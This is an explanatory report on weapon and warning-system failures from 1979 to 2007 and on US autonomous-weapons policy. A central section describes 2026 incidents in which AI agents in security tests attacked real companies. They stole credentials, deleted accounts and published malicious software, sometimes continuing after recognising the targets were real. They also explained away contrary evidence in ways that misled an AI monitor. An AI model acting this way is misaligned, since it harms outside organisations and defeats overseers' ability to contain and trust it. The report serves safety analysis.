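In Minab the target record was wrong, and no public account suggests that the missile malfunctioned. Equipment can also fail when the records are right. In 1991 a rounding error kept a Patriot missile battery from tracking an Iraqi missile. In 2001 a satellite-navigation receiver in Afghanistan reportedly displayed its own position after a battery change, and an American bomber attacked that position. Training data in 1979 and a failed computer chip in 1980 produced false warnings of Soviet nuclear attack. In 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along its own line of guns. The faults were small, and their harm depended largely on earlier design choices.

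### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that another 97 people were wounded and that no Patriot missiles were fired at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way one battery's computer converted time.

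When a Patriot radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next and ignores everything outside a small area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time, so an error in the time moves the gate.

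The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, reaching 36,000 after an hour. To convert the count into seconds, the computer had to multiply it by one tenth. In binary, one tenth never ends, just as one third never ends in decimal:

0.1 = 0.0001100110011001100…

The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had only 24 binary digits. Cutting the fraction off after 23 places, with one digit left for the sign, makes it too small by about 0.0000000954. GAO does not give this number, but it reproduces the errors in GAO's table. After *t* hours, the error in seconds is

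*t* × 36,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.00343*t*.

| Hours since the last restart | Error in the time | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 48 | 0.1648 seconds | 330 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

The system could no longer track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times that far. GAO's distances imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. At the lower Scud speed that GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift would be about 575 metres, still far too much for the system to track a Scud.

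GAO does not explain why the timing errors did not cancel. If the computer had simply subtracted the time of the last radar detection from the current time, both times would have been wrong by almost the same amount, and the errors would have nearly cancelled. But GAO did check the Army's findings against the program itself, so the link between running time and the shifted gate is well supported.

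The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February, the office in Alabama that maintained Patriot's software received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours, but nobody at the office calculated this. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a time. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that meant. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

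A restart would have reset the clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds. Six batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and ports, so commanders could probably have restarted them one at a time and kept most of the defence working. The crews had little reason to restart, because the message gave no time limit and GAO mentions no warning on the battery's screens.

Engineers had designed Patriot to defend against aircraft, moving often and running for only a few hours at each site. The rounding error mattered little under those conditions. In Saudi Arabia the Army kept batteries in fixed positions to defend against much faster missiles, and nothing in the system prevented them from running longer than intended. A timer that required a restart after eight hours would have prevented this failure even if nobody had found the rounding error. The designers could also have avoided the error by counting in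 sixteenths of a second, because one sixteenth has an exact binary form.

The Americans also had less data than the Israelis. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders declined to attach portable ones because they feared these might shut the system down. The fear was reasonable during an attack, but recording from one battery at a time would have limited the risk.

This case is closer to a pure machine failure than the friendly-fire incidents of 2003. The crew could not correct the computer's error because the computer never gave them a confirmed track to approve. Requiring human approval for each launch protects much better against wrongful attacks than against failures to fire at real threats.

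### The receiver in Afghanistan

On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb near friendly troops north of Kandahar. *Third U.S. Service Member Succumbs to 'Friendly Fire' Wounds* (Rhem, 2001) reports that it landed about 100 metres from them, killing three American soldiers and injuring 19. *Defense Department Report, December 5*, a US government summary of that day's briefing, adds that five Afghan opposition fighters died. A press report quoted in *friendly fire deaths traced to dead battery* (2002) says the bomb hit a command post whose occupants included Hamid Karzai, soon to be Afghanistan's interim prime minister.

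An Air Force combat controller on the ground had been directing the air strikes with a portable GPS receiver. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002) gives the most detailed sequence:

1. The controller worked out the target's position in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy F/A-18s.
2. A few minutes later he worked it out again in decimal degrees, the format the Air Force wanted for the B-52.
3. The receiver's battery was low, so he replaced it.
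4. The receiver restarted and calculated its own position, as its makers had programmed it to do.
5. The controller took these numbers for the target's position and passed them on.

Time's *The curse of friendly fire* describes the receiver itself as transmitting the aim point to the bomber, whereas in StrategyPage's version a person had a chance to notice that the numbers had changed. StrategyPage's account is more specific, but both are second-hand. Hunter Keeter reported that US Central Command and the Air Force had formed a team to review the incident. The public explanation of the battery change rests on press reports, so it is plausible but less certain than the clock error at Dhahran.

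If the reports are right, the receiver worked as designed. Showing the user's own position by default is sensible when a lost soldier switches the device on, but dangerous when the device is also used for choosing targets, because he could call a strike on himself. A safer receiver would restart in targeting mode with a blank target field. Alternatively, it could save the old target through a battery change, but it should then mark the coordinates as old and make the user confirm them, since the enemy may have moved.

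A blank field would have shown the controller that the coordinates were missing, and he would have had to measure the target again during a battle. That delay is usually much better than a plausible wrong answer, because a full set of coordinates gives the user no sign of a fault.

The aircraft could also compare the target with the position of the team requesting the strike. If the two are identical, the software should refuse to release the bomb until the controller has confirmed the target by voice. Troops about to be overrun sometimes need bombs very close to their own position, so the software should not forbid such a strike altogether. But the controller should have to state that he wants one, so that an accidental restart alone cannot cause it.

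The two coordinate formats added an unnecessary step. If both services had accepted the same format, the controller could have reused the position he had just sent to the Navy jets. He would also have had a written figure to compare with the one the receiver displayed after the battery change.

### False warnings of a Soviet attack

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters, collects warnings of missile attack from satellites and radars. On 9 November 1979, its computers falsely reported a Soviet attack. Screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that someone had accidentally fed a test scenario into the live warning computers. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, from the American advocacy group the Union of Concerned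 Scientists, attributes the error to a technician who loaded a training tape.

NORAD passed the warning to other command posts, and an airborne command post took off without the president. Accounts conflict on whether nuclear bomber crews also went on alert. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, about six minutes after the warning, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation.

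A hardware fault caused the next major alarm. US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated it, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), gives the fullest account. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines towards the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The screen then cleared. Soon afterwards it showed missiles launched from Soviet territory, and the Pentagon's command centre received a separate warning of missiles from submarines.

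The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. GAO later told Congress that the chip cost 46 cents. NORAD continuously sent test messages to check that its lines to the other command posts were open. They used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

A trivial fault looked like a nuclear attack because the message used to check the line included missile numbers. If the message had left them out, the same chip could still have garbled it but would have been much less likely to produce a believable warning. NORAD had also given its own staff no display of what they were sending, so they could not see the warning that had alarmed Strategic Air Command.

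Checking the sender's identity would not have helped, because the false warnings came from the real NORAD over the proper lines. Authentication can confirm who sent a message without showing that its contents are true. A program with authority to retaliate on an authenticated NORAD warning would have been authorized to act on these false ones.

### Why officers did not believe the warnings

In June 1980, officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

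The sensors provided the strongest evidence because they did not share the fault. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, while radars detect the missile itself. Data from the satellites and one of the main radar systems also went directly to the other command posts without passing through NORAD's faulty equipment, so officers could check NORAD's claim against it.

The protection was incomplete. Several other radars reported only to NORAD, so an error at NORAD could have affected their data for every recipient. The odd pattern of the numbers was also partly luck. The 1979 training data simulated a realistic attack, so the missing sensor reports mattered much more. Low tension with the Soviet Union in November 1979 added to officers' doubts, but the same data would have looked more credible during a crisis.

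Experience also gave officers a good reason to wait for confirmation. In the 18 months to June 1980, NORAD and the other command posts held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, or roughly two a week. None of the detections was an attack. That experience could also have made officers too slow to accept a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that arrived while they were still looking for the source of false data. The events of 3 June give some grounds for concern, because the senators found "an air of confusion" even after officers had rejected the warning.

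GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", but Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. The sequence of events supports the senators, since starting a bomber's engines is reversible and many further decisions would have had to follow. However, the crew of one aircraft, the airborne command post for the Pacific, continued the procedure and took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. An automated response therefore needs a cancellation signal that reaches every step already under way.

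After the incidents, Strategic Air Command changed its rule for alerting bomber crews. Its duty officer had previously alerted them at any sign of an attack, but would now, under most conditions, first compare NORAD's warning with data received directly from the sensors. The comparison takes time, and bombers on the ground might have only minutes to escape. Starting the engines during the comparison is a reasonable compromise, although an enemy watching the airfields might mistake it for preparation to attack.

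### Keeping tests away from live systems

On 6 June 1980, NORAD tried to find the fault by running its equipment in the same configuration as on 3 June. The fault recurred, and because NORAD had not disconnected Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, both again received warnings of attack. A memo in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) called the information almost identical to that of 3 June. Some bomber crews started their engines again.

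The Air Force opened a separate test centre that September. The $16 million centre had equipment equivalent to the live system's, so engineers could test programs without sending the results to commanders. GAO judged that this should prevent another error like the one in 1979. The centre could not have solved the June 1980 problem by itself, because the faulty chip was in the live equipment. Engineers would have had to move the suspect parts to the test centre or block outgoing messages while they worked.

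Physical separation is safer than a label that marks data as an exercise, because a tired operator can overlook a label and a faulty program can remove it. Officers might also ignore a real attack if a system wrongly labelled it a test. AI agents made a related mistake in 2026, when they took real organisations' systems for test targets.

Test and live systems could also use different cryptographic keys. The live warning computer would then reject anything signed with a test key, even if someone connected the wrong cable or loaded the wrong tape. This would fail if staff copied the live key to the test centre for convenience, so technicians should regularly send a harmless test message and check that the live system rejects it.

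NORAD changed the line-check messages to an ordinary communications format and installed an alarm that sounds when a real missile warning goes out. It also added software that follows each message through every stage of preparation and compares the output with the original input. The comparison has to start with the original input because a check number calculated after the chip had inserted the twos would match the corrupted message, and the receiver would find nothing wrong.

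Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, still told President Jimmy Carter to be prepared for another false alert. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), he expected "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis. The record of 1979 and 1980 supports that expectation, but the people assessing those alerts had independent sensor data and enough time to check it. The crews in the 2010 missile outage could not at first tell a fault from an intruder.

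### The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007, a 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape. The first press reports described a computerised weapon out of control. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), citing another newspaper, reported that the gun had swung wildly and fired hundreds of shells while an officer risked her life trying to stop it.

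Some people soon suspected the software. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, quoted Richard Young, the head of a defence company, who said he could not believe the cause was purely mechanical. He said he had seen such a gun go out of control several times during trials of an upgrade in the 1990s, knocking down a temporary barrier of steel poles and rope. Young also said he had heard that the manufacturer had warned against fully automatic control. A week after the accident, Boing Boing (2007) repeated a Wired post that described modern weapons of this kind as "essentially robotic", and The Register asked in *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) whether a software glitch was to blame.

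By then the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, had given parliament a different account. According to *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. Their crews had set them to manual, which meant aiming each gun and then clamping its barrels in position. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung fully to the left and one barrel fired a burst along the line.

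The size and length of the burst are uncertain. Lekota said in a written statement that the gun fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported that he said the burst lasted one-eighth of a second. That would mean at least 120 shots per second from one barrel, an implausible rate for a cannon of this size. A later ITWeb report attributes eight shells in two seconds to him. All these versions contradict the early story of hundreds of shells and leave too little time for anyone to reach an emergency switch.

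In January 2008 the military inquiry reported a mechanical failure. According to *Lekota* (Semono, 2008), the break was in the connection between the selector lever for the gun's hand motor and the gearbox that turns the gun. The inquiry also found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that police investigators agreed the cause was mechanical.

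The mechanical explanation is much stronger than the software theory. It is based on a broken part and similar damage in other guns, while the software theory relied mainly on the weapon's reputation and on trials a decade earlier. Some doubt remains because the full report was not published. In Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, the opposition politician Pieter Groenewald complained that the government had withheld the completed report and left questions about negligence unanswered. It is also unclear whether the repair just before the accident contributed to it.

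No computer chose a target at Lohatlha, and the crew had resumed firing when the gun turned. The accident is therefore weak evidence about autonomous weapons, although people still cite it as an accident involving one. It is much better evidence about safeguards that work in only one mode. A computer kept each gun within preset boundaries in electric mode, but in manual mode the crew depended on the clamp, which did not stop the gun from turning after the break.

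A physical stop on the mounting would have worked in either mode. Young told Engelbrecht that end-stops, which block a gun from turning beyond a set angle, were not in place, and that they would also have disconnected the electrical and hydraulic systems. The inquiry's published findings do not confirm this, but Groenewald asked a similar question about fixed safety pins. If stops had limited each gun to ten degrees on either side of centre (an invented limit), it could still have covered about 350 metres each way at a range of 2,000 metres, which is ample for a fixed target. The neighbouring gun would have been 80 degrees beyond the stop.

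Such a narrow limit would be useless in combat, because an anti-aircraft gun has to follow aircraft across much of the sky. Crews could use removable stops for training and replace them in war with wider ones that still protect neighbouring positions. A switch on the mounting, independent of the aiming computer, should also disconnect the firing circuit when the barrel enters a forbidden angle. A stop was more important in this exercise because instructors had placed the guns in a straight line for teaching, so a gun turned sideways pointed at all the others.

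Inspection could have found the weakness sooner. If the ten damaged guns had sheared pins before the accident, checking eight of the 48 guns at random would have had about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. But technicians needed a reason to look, and the manufacturer had not reported the failure abroad. Lekota said it had also not given South Africa the necessary maintenance instructions. The inquiry recommended that engineers redesign the gun for safer handling and that the army retest it before returning it to service.

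## AI agents that attacked real organisations during security tests in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computer systems of real organisations during security tests. The testers had authorised the agents to attack invented companies on simulated networks, but some of the test machines had internet access by mistake. Some agents mistook real systems for part of the simulation, the reverse of a 1979 error in which a live warning system treated training data as a real attack. Other agents attacked systems they had recognised as real.

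Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, ran the test environments in all three companies' cases. In Anthropic's tests, the agent had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It worked for 10 to 34 hours without anyone approving its individual steps. The cases are therefore better evidence about unsupervised AI systems than the shootdowns of friendly aircraft, in which people usually made the final decision. But the agents controlled no weapons, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products.

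### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, described three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

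| Agent | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | Briefly considered that the target might be unrelated to the test, then continued |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked one company in four runs, took credentials and user records, and deleted a user account | Recognised a real company and continued |
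| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and entered a security company's database | Explained the signs away and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's systems and downloaded files | Eventually recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic told the agents in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but did not list the systems they could attack or limit where they could search. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that in one scenario the agents also received the target's name and its addresses on the internal network. These accounts can both be true, because telling an agent where its target is does not forbid it to search elsewhere. The agents also had a working internet connection, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding with Irregular.

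Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it had the same name as the fictional target in a security test. Irregular had chosen a name that it believed no company used, but the name matched a real website. After failing to find the flag on the simulated system, the agent searched more widely and found the real company. Similarly, some people were reportedly put on the Lavender list because they shared a name with a fighter.

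Two other agents lost contact with their assigned targets. The internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut its own connection to its target. Opus 4.6 then tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it attacked someone else's machine.

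A working way to give up might have prevented much of this. Anthropic later replayed the internal research model's run with an added instruction that the model could end an impossible task without penalty. When the replays started just after the model discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time.

### What Meta and Google have disclosed

Meta disclosed its case on 5 August, saying that a configuration error by Irregular had given its Muse Spark model internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's security (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited an unnamed person who said the model had also changed that company's internal systems. EDRM (2026), an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, noted that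 Meta had not confirmed this or released a full incident report.

In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about such incidents. Meta and Google appear to have published much less than Anthropic. It is unclear how they stated the tests' limits, or whether their agents stopped when there were signs that a target was real.

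Irregular says that the public disclosures after Anthropic's concerned the same problem, and that several customers' models attacked the real domain that matched the name in the test. Opus 4.7 also found accounts on the real company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. One wrong name in a shared test may therefore have led several developers' agents to attack the same company. Testing more models could not have corrected the error, because they all received the same false record.

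### Two mistakes about the target

The agents had no explicit list of permitted targets, so they had to work out which systems belonged to the exercise. They often treated a system as permitted because they could reach it. This rule works on a sealed network, where every machine belongs to the testers, but on an open network it makes much of the internet a permitted target. As in the case of the school in Minab, the agents used a classification that might once have been correct but was now wrong.

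Mythos 5 repeatedly described real systems as simulated, which is an error of identification. Opus 4.7 correctly wrote that it had reached a real company, but made an error of authorisation by assuming that the company had agreed to take part.

Anthropic tested this difference by replaying parts of the Opus 4.7 run with altered evidence. In the unchanged version, the agent acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of replays. A record showing that the business was years old lowered the rate only to 67 per cent. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not allowed lowered the rate to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those replays the agent only read information. A direct instruction from the operator lowered the rate to zero.

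A system that checks only whether a target is real would not have prevented the Opus 4.7 attack. The system also needs evidence that an authorised person has approved that particular target. In war, a notice posted by the target or a public map listing it as a school should only prompt a check, because an enemy could fake either.

### Instructions and network limits

A written limit works only if the agent reads it correctly and keeps following it. In replays of the Mythos 5 run, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were permitted targets. The agent stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three turns since the reminder. An instruction given at the start of a run lasting many hours could therefore lose much of its effect.

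Anthropic's original wording, "You do not have internet access", probably made matters worse because it described the environment without telling the agent to stay off the internet. An agent given that description has reason to interpret a working connection as part of the simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the agent finds a connection.

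A network limit works however the agent interprets its orders. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck said in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* that "a model's own judgement is not a containment control". He recommended blocking outside connections by default and recording every attempt to make one. His company has a commercial interest in security, but blocking outside connections would have prevented all four incidents.

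These tests showed that network limits can also be set wrongly. Engineers can leave a connection open or put a real company's address on the list of permitted targets. Before each run, they should try to reach a forbidden address from inside the test network and confirm that the attempt fails. For a weapon, the equivalent would be a control outside the AI program that blocks release except at approved coordinates. Such a control would still have allowed the strike on the Minab school, because commanders had approved those coordinates.

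Some tests need a real internet connection to be realistic. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed one in its tests of agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models. ComplexDiscovery reports that the institute recorded 19 actions it had not authorised but found no resulting harm. Instructions and live supervision matter much more in such tests, because network restrictions cannot block every forbidden action without also blocking permitted ones.

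### When an agent should stop

An agent told that it is in a simulation should begin with some confidence that this is true. But that confidence should fall as contrary signs accumulate. Suppose, as an invented example, that it starts with a 1 per cent estimate that the target is real, and that each new sign is five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the signs are independent, the estimate after *k* signs is

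5^*k* / (5^*k* + 99).

The estimate is then about 5 per cent after one sign, 20 per cent after two and 56 per cent after three. An agent that starts with an estimate of zero never changes it. The F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994 had this problem.

An agent should stop long before it estimates a 50 per cent chance that its target is real. If attacking a real company is 100 times as bad as abandoning a test, it should stop when the chance is above 1 per cent. In one replay, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and the model estimated 5 per cent. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 1 to 2 per cent or less and did not stop.

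Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each result from the original run without the surrounding history, and these copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the agent had clearly labelled only about 1 per cent as coming from real systems. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the agent interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

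Anthropic also tested adding signs that the system was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software. The agent then acknowledged that the system might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still continued in roughly 45 per cent, about the same rate as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet made it abandon publication every time, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

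In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged by the internal research model's decision to stop, but later replays make that decision look much more like luck. The replays started from the moment when the agent had recognised a real company, and it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of them.

In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs respectively. Anthropic's test program was designed to provoke such actions, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

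The consequences of a weapon stopping depend on the mission, and an enemy could plant false signs to make it pause. Commanders could set a different limit for each type of mission, but they should not let the agent choose its own limit while it is trying to complete the task.

### Changes to the tests

Anthropic admitted in August that it had been relying largely on the configuration of the test environment as its only layer of defence. It paused external security tests of unreleased models, and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that it had also paused some training for several weeks. When the external tests resumed, Anthropic asked outside testers to follow these rules:

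- Block internet access by default, and verify this before every test.
- State the permitted targets, actions and network limits in every prompt.
- Confirm beforehand that the agent can solve the task without going outside those limits.
- Monitor the run live, and end it if the agent exceeds them.

Irregular disabled the faulty test and said it would recheck fictional names before each run, because someone may register a matching website after engineers write the scenario. It also plans to agree each test's setup more clearly with its customers and to have people review more of the agents' actions.

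Live monitoring is especially important because the failures were rare. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read the records of 500 runs chosen at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of finding a harmful one. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of records, after the tests had finished.

An agent's explanation can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that one of its existing AI monitors, which reviews records after a run, would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent had written that everything was simulated. The figure rose to about 50 per cent when Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the agent's reasoning. A monitor should therefore assess the actions first, without the agent's explanation.

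Anthropic is also changing how it trains its models. It had tried some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a legitimate obstacle makes a task impossible, but didn't use them to train the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. A version trained with more of these exercises showed less biased reasoning in simulated tests.

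### What outsiders have not verified

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which investigated its own models with help from its own AI systems, though it did publish findings that contradicted its earlier account. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' behaviour, largely because the agents had written that they were in a simulation. In September it said it had relied too heavily on those statements.

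Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The result is reassuring, but Claude could not have caught a case that the first scan missed. Outsiders also cannot easily check the harm, because the companies have not named the victims. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

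In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The office counted about three months between the earliest incident and its discovery. The January incident came to light in August, so the longest delay was about seven months.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic promised to give it wide access to records and to let employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. In October, its researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) separately published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could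 veto publication, although it made no redactions.

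## The US rules for autonomous weapons, and how much testing can prove

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It aims to make attacks on unintended targets less likely and less harmful. It covers weapons from guided missiles to armed drones, but not mines, unarmed drones or cyber weapons. AI agents like those that broke into companies' systems in 2026 would therefore fall outside it, even if the military ran them. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive also does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

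As of early December 2026, the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one, although its replacement was due by 3 September. The Trump administration ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the policy in a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, and gave it 90 days to do so (DefenseScoop, 2026).

### Which weapons count as autonomous, and who approves them

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group but a model of tank does not, so a drone sent to look for any tank of a given model is autonomous.

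An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can stop before it does unacceptable damage. A Patriot battery in automatic mode is one example.

The word "intended" makes the boundary less clear, because two identical drones could belong to different classes if their users had different plans for them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that American policy does not require a "human in the loop", although officials often claim it does. Designers only have to let the people in charge of the weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

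Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. Both approvals require the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them before service. No official can give approval alone, as with two-person control of nuclear weapons, but the approval covers a type of weapon rather than each shot.

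| Type of weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | Not required |
| Operator-supervised, defending bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or mass attacks, and aimed only at equipment | Not required |
| Operator-supervised, defending uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and aimed only at equipment | Not required |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment | Not required |
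| Any other autonomous weapon, including one that selects people as targets | Required twice |

Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, gives aircraft as an example of "equipment" that can have people inside it. A new air-defence system that worked like Patriot could therefore avoid senior review, even though Patriot killed three allied airmen in 2003. The exemption has a reasonable purpose, because these weapons have to stop missiles that arrive within seconds. That is a reason to let them fire quickly in battle, but a much weaker reason to skip a review years earlier.

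An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, considers this requirement one of the most important additions made in 2023.

### What the Pentagon requires when something fails

The main requirements apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, including weapons that do not need senior review. The armed forces must:

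- test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody expected
- protect the system against tampering and hacking
- show trained operators the system's status, and make clear which actions they must take and which the weapon will take
- give operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off
- keep each attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and have the weapon stop or ask an operator if it cannot do so.

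The display rule addresses the confusion between preparing and firing that, in Hawley's account, caused the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003. A display that warned "the system will fire when a launcher is ready" could have prevented the shootdown. The rule is less helpful for a ship like the Gettysburg, because it requires feedback on "system status" but does not explicitly require the weapon to test its own identification equipment.

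The limits on time and area are probably the most valuable safeguard, because they still work when the weapon cannot recognise its target. A drone restricted to one valley for half an hour cannot attack a school 50 kilometres away, however badly it classifies buildings. The drone does need an accurate position fix, so designers have to protect it against false navigation signals.

An off switch is useful only if an operator can reach it in time. Scharre explains that the 2012 directive exempted supervised weapons from senior review only when people were with the weapons and could shut them down by hand. Since 2023, a weapon in another location can defend a base over a network. If the network fails, the operator may be unable to stop the weapon. Engineers could make it shut down whenever it loses a regular signal from its operator, but an enemy could then disable the base's defences by jamming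 that signal.

These measures do little about wrong target data. A missile can pass every reliability test and still hit a school because officers approved the wrong coordinates. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, senior reviewers must verify that someone will monitor changes in its "data inputs". This check does not cover weapons exempt from senior review, such as a missile that attacks only what an operator has selected.

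### When a weapon loses contact with its operators

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set a specific rule for lost communications. The rule covered only semi-autonomous weapons on board, or integrated with, unmanned platforms such as drones. If communications degraded or failed, these weapons were not allowed to select and attack a target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

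The rule did not cover autonomous weapons, or semi-autonomous weapons on crewed aircraft and ships. It also allowed a drone to continue towards a target that someone had selected before the link failed, even if civilians had since arrived or the commander had changed the plan.

The 2023 version omits this rule, though the practical effect may be small. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, so it cannot use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons and needs senior review unless another exemption applies. The 2012 wording was still better in one respect, because it gave engineers a specific behaviour to prevent and test for. The current text only lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure that they must guard against. The next version should restore the old rule and require every autonomous weapon to have an approved response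 to lost contact.

Communication links often weaken and recover several times during a mission. An article from the Modern War Institute proposes that a weapon lose permissions as soon as the evidence supporting them deteriorates, but regain them only after enough new evidence has accumulated. A brief return of the signal would then not be enough to let the weapon attack. But an enemy could keep the weapon restricted with short bursts of jamming.

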